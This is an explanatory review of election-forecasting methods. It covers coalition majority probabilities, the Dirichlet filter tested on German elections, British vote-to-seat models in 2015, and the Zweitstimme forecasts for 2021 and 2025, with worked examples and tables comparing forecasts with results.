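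The uncertainty in a coalition's combined share depends on whether its parties tend to gain and lose together. Suppose parties A and B have an estimated 48.5% between them and need more than 47%. The standard deviation is 1.5 points for A's share and 1.0 for B's.

| Correlation between A and B | Standard deviation of combined share | Probability of a majority |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.9 | 95% |
| 0 | 1.8 | 80% |
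| 0.5 | 2.2 | 75% |

The correlation is strongly negative if the two parties mainly exchange voters with each other, for example when supporters of a large party vote for its small partner to get it over the threshold. It is positive if a scandal hurts both. An analyst who draws each party's share independently assumes a correlation of zero and would report 80% in all three cases.

### The test on German elections

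In *Estimating Coalition Majorities during Political Campaigns based on Pre-election Polls*, Stoetzer and Orlowski used their Dirichlet filter to track each coalition's chances of a majority over the year before each of the seven German federal elections from 1994 to 2017.

The probabilities often moved in the right direction, but not always early enough. In the filter's estimates, the governing coalition of the CDU/CSU and FDP had no chance of keeping its majority a year before the 1994 election, but it was clearly ahead four months before the vote and won. In 2002, the SPD and Greens kept their majority after a late recovery that the filter missed, because only polls from the last week showed the SPD ahead. In 2013, the chances of the CDU/CSU and FDP rose in the final weeks, but the FDP then failed to reach 5%. By 2017, the only traditional two-party coalition with a good chance of a majority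 was the CDU/CSU and SPD.

To validate the method, Stoetzer and Orlowski grouped seven possible coalitions by the share of seats they eventually won. Throughout the year before the election, the estimated probability of a majority was 1 for coalitions that ended above 60% and 0 for those that ended below 40%. As the election approached, the probability rose for coalitions that ended between 55% and 60% and fell for those between 40% and 45%. For coalitions that ended between 45% and 55%, it moved towards 0.5, and the estimates from a year before the election separated winners from losers better than later ones did.

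This shows that the filter can identify lopsided contests, which is fairly easy. A stricter test would check whether coalitions given a 70% probability of a majority win one about 70% of the time. The cases are also not independent, because the same few parties appear in several coalitions.

Stoetzer and Orlowski compared the Dirichlet filter with two alternatives, a calculation directly from the polls and a separate linear filter for each party. It explained the final outcomes better than either. They say it did better than the separate filters because those do not make the parties' shares sum to 100%, which can distort the coalition probabilities, especially when polls are sparse.

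A calculation supports this explanation, though the effect is modest. Suppose that after one poll of 1,000 people, A and B have 40% and 8%, and their opponents C and D have 35% and 10%. The coalition of A and B leads by 3 points, and the standard deviation of that lead is 3.0 points. Drawing each share independently would reduce the standard deviation to 2.5 points and raise the estimated probability of a majority from 84% to 88%. With many more polls, both methods would put the probability close to 100%. The two kinds of filter also discount old polls differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the sum-to-one constraint.

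### A snapshot of current support

The probabilities from the Dirichlet filter are for an election held today, and Stoetzer and Orlowski warn against reading them as forecasts of the next government. For example, the coalition that won the 1994 election had no chance in the filter's estimates a year earlier.

The difference can be large even shortly before an election. Suppose a coalition has 48%, its opponents have 46%, and pollsters interview 8,000 people a week. With λ at 0.35, the filter's standard deviation for the coalition's lead is about 0.9 points, so the probability of a majority is 99%. If all the polls also share an error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the coalition's share, the probability falls to 74%. If the election is also 60 days away and the coalition's share has a daily volatility of 0.23 points, the probability falls further, to 66%.

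### From votes to seats in Britain

Britain elects one member of parliament in each constituency, and the candidate with the most votes wins. National shares therefore don't determine how many seats a party gets. The usual shortcut is uniform national swing, which adds the change in a party's national share to its previous share in every constituency. If the Conservatives gain 2 points nationally and Labour loses 1, the Conservatives are projected to take every seat where they were less than 3 points behind Labour.

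In 2010, Fisher and colleagues used a polls-to-votes-to-seats method, which pools the polls, forecasts the vote from them and then converts the vote into seats. Their team and five other academic teams all correctly predicted that no party would have a majority. The Conservatives won 307 seats, 19 short of a majority. Predicting this outcome was a fairly easy test, because a forecast could be wrong by many seats and still get it right.

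Four of the team's five members revised the method for 2015 in *From Polls to Votes to Seats* (Ford, Jennings and colleagues, 2016). In the revised method, the forecast of support changes more smoothly as election day approaches. They also extended the seat simulations to more parties and added information about individual constituencies, including local polls.

### Joining national and constituency polls

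In 2015, Hanretty and colleagues estimated current support in each of the 632 constituencies in England, Scotland and Wales. Besides the national polls, they used 187 published constituency polls and the answers of YouGov's national respondents, sorted by constituency. Their model predicts each party's local support from past results, region, the characteristics of residents and whether the sitting MP is standing again. It then adjusts the prediction where there are local data. These data were 68 days old on average, so the model also adds the change in national support since each poll.

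Question wording made a large difference to the Liberal Democrats' share in the polls. Some polls asked only which party people would vote for, while others told them to think about their own constituency and its candidates. Hanretty and colleagues fitted a regression in which 15% for the Liberal Democrats on the first question corresponded to 23% on the second. The model converts between the two.

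The constituency estimates have to agree with the forecast of national shares. Uniform swing could make them agree, but it produces negative shares in some constituencies when a party's support collapses. The Liberal Democrats lost 15.5 points nationally in 2015, and Fisher and Lewis-Beck, in *Forecasting the 2015 British General Election*, count 152 constituencies where the party had won less than 15.5% of the vote in 2010.

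Hanretty and colleagues instead transform each local share v with a function G that can take any value, add the same amount x everywhere, and transform back:

new share = G⁻¹(G(v) + x)

They choose x so that the new shares, weighted by the number of voters in each constituency, average to the national forecast. Suppose a party has 10% in one constituency and 38% in another of the same size, and its national share falls from 24% to 8%. Uniform swing would give −6% and 22%. If G is the logit, x is −1.39 and the new shares are 2.7% and 13.3%. The function they chose is nearly a straight line except near 0% and 100%, so between those extremes it gives results close to uniform swing.

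### The British forecasts of 2015

The Conservatives unexpectedly won a majority in 2015. The table compares the forecasts that Fisher and Lewis-Beck list with the result. The total error is the sum of the absolute errors for the four parties, so a seat given to the wrong party counts twice.

| Forecast | Conservative lead over Labour (points) | Conservatives | Labour | Liberal Democrats | SNP | Total error |
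|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform swing from the final polls | 0 | 270 | 285 | 19 | 55 | 126 |
| Ford and colleagues | 2 | 274 | 272 | 24 | 53 | 116 |
| Hanretty and colleagues | 2 | 278 | 267 | 27 | 53 | 110 |
| Fisher | 3 | 285 | 262 | 25 | 53 | 96 |
| Result | 6 | 331 | 232 | 8 | 56 | |

None of the 12 academic forecasts came within 30 seats of the result for either main party. All three models in the table did better than uniform swing from the final polls, mainly because they forecast that the governing Conservatives would recover some support. They also correctly predicted that the Scottish National Party (SNP) would win nearly every seat in Scotland.

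The intervals were too narrow. The Conservative result fell outside Hanretty and colleagues' 90% interval of 252 to 305 seats, and the results for Labour and the Liberal Democrats also fell outside their intervals. None of the 2,000 simulated elections produced a Conservative majority, so the model's probability of one was below about 0.15%.

### Separating the two sources of error

A seat forecast can fail because the national shares are wrong or because the conversion to seats is wrong. To test the conversion alone, Hanretty and colleagues replaced their national forecast with the actual national shares. The typical error in a party's constituency share was then 2.6 points, compared with 3.8 for the usual shortcut, uniform swing, applied separately in England, Scotland and Wales. Most of the problem was in the national shares. The team had forecast a Conservative lead of 1.6 points, and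 the actual lead was 6.5.

The conversion from votes to seats still added some error. Fisher and Lewis-Beck report that the Conservatives did better in marginal seats than the correct national shares would have suggested, which gained them about ten seats. That would account for about a fifth of the 53 seats by which Hanretty and colleagues underestimated the party. Lebo and Norpoth's early forecast of a 7.1-point Conservative lead was close to the actual lead, but it also left the party short of a majority.

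The Liberal Democrat forecasts show how errors in forecast vote shares can look like errors in converting votes to seats. Forecasters who used constituency polls predicted more seats for the party than uniform swing did, and it won only eight. But according to Fisher and Lewis-Beck, adjusting the constituency polls to the correct national shares would have reduced the forecast to single digits. Uniform swing would also have given about the right total, even though it implies negative vote shares in many constituencies, so a correct seat total is weak evidence for a conversion method.

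The model of Hanretty and colleagues picked the winner in 570 of 632 constituencies, the same number as the betting markets. The markets' probabilities were slightly better, with a Brier score (their average squared error) of 0.145 against the model's 0.151. Hanretty and colleagues concluded that they should work on estimating the likely size of polling errors rather than try to predict their direction.

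### Zweitstimme in 2021

Stoetzer and colleagues publish the forecasts of their log-ratio model under the name Zweitstimme, German for the second vote, which voters cast for a party. In *The Zweitstimme Model*, Gschwend, Müller and colleagues forecast the September 2021 election 100 days in advance. The election results are from Forschungsgruppe Wahlen's *SPD-Wahlsieg und CDU/CSU-Debakel* (2021).

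| Party | Forecast | 83% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 31 | 25 to 39 | 24.1 |
| Greens | 17 | 12 to 23 | 14.8 |
| SPD | 15 | 11 to 19 | 25.7 |
| FDP | 12 | 8 to 16 | 11.5 |
| AfD | 11 | 8 to 14 | 10.3 |
| Left Party | 7 | 5 to 9 | 4.9 |
| Others | 6 | 5 to 8 | 8.7 |

The root-mean-square error was 5.1 points, compared with about 3.4 at a similar distance from the 2017 election. Three of the seven intervals contain the result, and the Left Party's result is too close to the rounded limit of its interval to tell whether it falls inside. The SPD's result was more than three standard deviations above the forecast. A long lead time makes errors larger, but the intervals should have allowed for that. Other forecasters also missed the collapse of the CDU/CSU. A model described in LSE EUROPP's *The 2021 German federal election* (2021) had the party on 29.9%.

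The next table compares the coalition probabilities with the seats the parties won, as listed in the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025). A majority required 368 of the 735 seats.

| Coalition | Probability of a majority | Seats won |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU, Greens and FDP | over 99% | 406 |
| CDU/CSU and Greens | 67% | 315 |
| CDU/CSU and SPD | 47% | 403 |
| SPD, Greens and FDP | 29% | 415 |
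| CDU/CSU and FDP | 20% | 288 |
| SPD, Greens and Left Party | 6% | 363 |

The SPD, Greens and FDP formed the government under the SPD's Olaf Scholz, whom Gschwend and colleagues had given a 3% chance of becoming chancellor.

They also forecast the size of parliament, which was not fixed in 2021. If a party won more districts than its share of the party vote entitled it to, it kept the extra seats, and the other parties received additional ones to restore proportionality. Simulating this requires a simulated winner in each of the 299 districts as well as the national shares. The forecast was 814 seats. Its interval, from 726 to 905, just included the actual number.

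### Zweitstimme in 2025

A reform then fixed the number of seats at 630. A party that wins more districts in a state than its party vote justifies no longer keeps the extra seats, so its district winners with the lowest vote shares do not get seats. The official figures for 2025 imply that this happened in 23 districts. The reform also abolished an exception to the 5% threshold for parties that win at least three districts, but the Constitutional Court restored it, as *Simulation der Wahlkreisergebnisse im Vorfeld der Bundestagswahl 2025* explains. Because of this exception, the Left Party received 39 seats in 2021 with 4.9% of the vote and three districts.

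In *The Zweitstimme Forecast for the German Federal Election 2025*, Erfort, Stoetzer and colleagues (2025) added a district forecast to each of their 10,000 draws. They assumed proportional swing, which multiplies a party's previous share in every district by the same factor. If the CDU/CSU rises from 24.2% to 29.7% nationally, a district where it had 20.2% goes to 24.8%. They then used a regression to predict the votes for each candidate from the party's share, its candidate's previous share and two other variables. In each draw, a party enters parliament if it has at least 5% of the party vote or wins three districts.

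Forecasts from a similar district model, made 36 days before each election from 2009 to 2017, had been right about roughly 90% of the district winners. In 2021 the figure was only about 80%, even though the forecast was made 18 days before the vote. The main reason was that the AfD won districts where the model had forecast a win for another party.

The forecast of 30 January 2025, 24 days before the election, was much more accurate than the one for 2021.

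| Party | Forecast | 83% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 29.2 | 24.0 to 34.7 | 28.5 |
| AfD | 20.4 | 16.1 to 24.8 | 20.8 |
| SPD | 16.2 | 12.7 to 19.8 | 16.4 |
| Greens | 13.3 | 10.3 to 16.4 | 11.6 |
| BSW | 6.1 | 3.1 to 9.7 | 4.98 |
| FDP | 4.2 | 3.1 to 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Left Party | 4.1 | up to 5.3 | 8.8 |

The root-mean-square error was 2.0 points, or 0.9 without the Left Party. Six of the seven intervals contained the result, the same number as in the final forecast for 2017. Adding the 2021 forecast brings the total to 15 or 16 out of 21, somewhat fewer than the 17 or 18 expected from 83% intervals. This is a rough check at best, because the three forecasts had very different lead times and errors within one election are correlated.

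The model badly underestimated the Left Party's chances. Erfort and colleagues gave it a 13% chance of entering parliament and a 3% chance of winning three districts. They noted that the second figure might be too low because the party had nominated well-known candidates in three promising districts. It won six districts and easily cleared the threshold.

The coalition forecasts were more accurate. The CDU/CSU and SPD had a 73% chance of a majority and together won 328 seats, 12 more than they needed. The CDU/CSU and Greens had a 49% chance and together won 293, too few for a majority.

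The CDU/CSU and SPD's majority depended on the BSW missing the 5% threshold. The BSW won 2,472,947 votes, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin, which was fewer than 10,000 short of 5%. If it had won those extra votes, the vote shares would have been almost the same, but the CDU/CSU and SPD would have had 49.2% of the votes that counted towards seats instead of 52.1%. They would have won about 310 seats, six too few for a majority.
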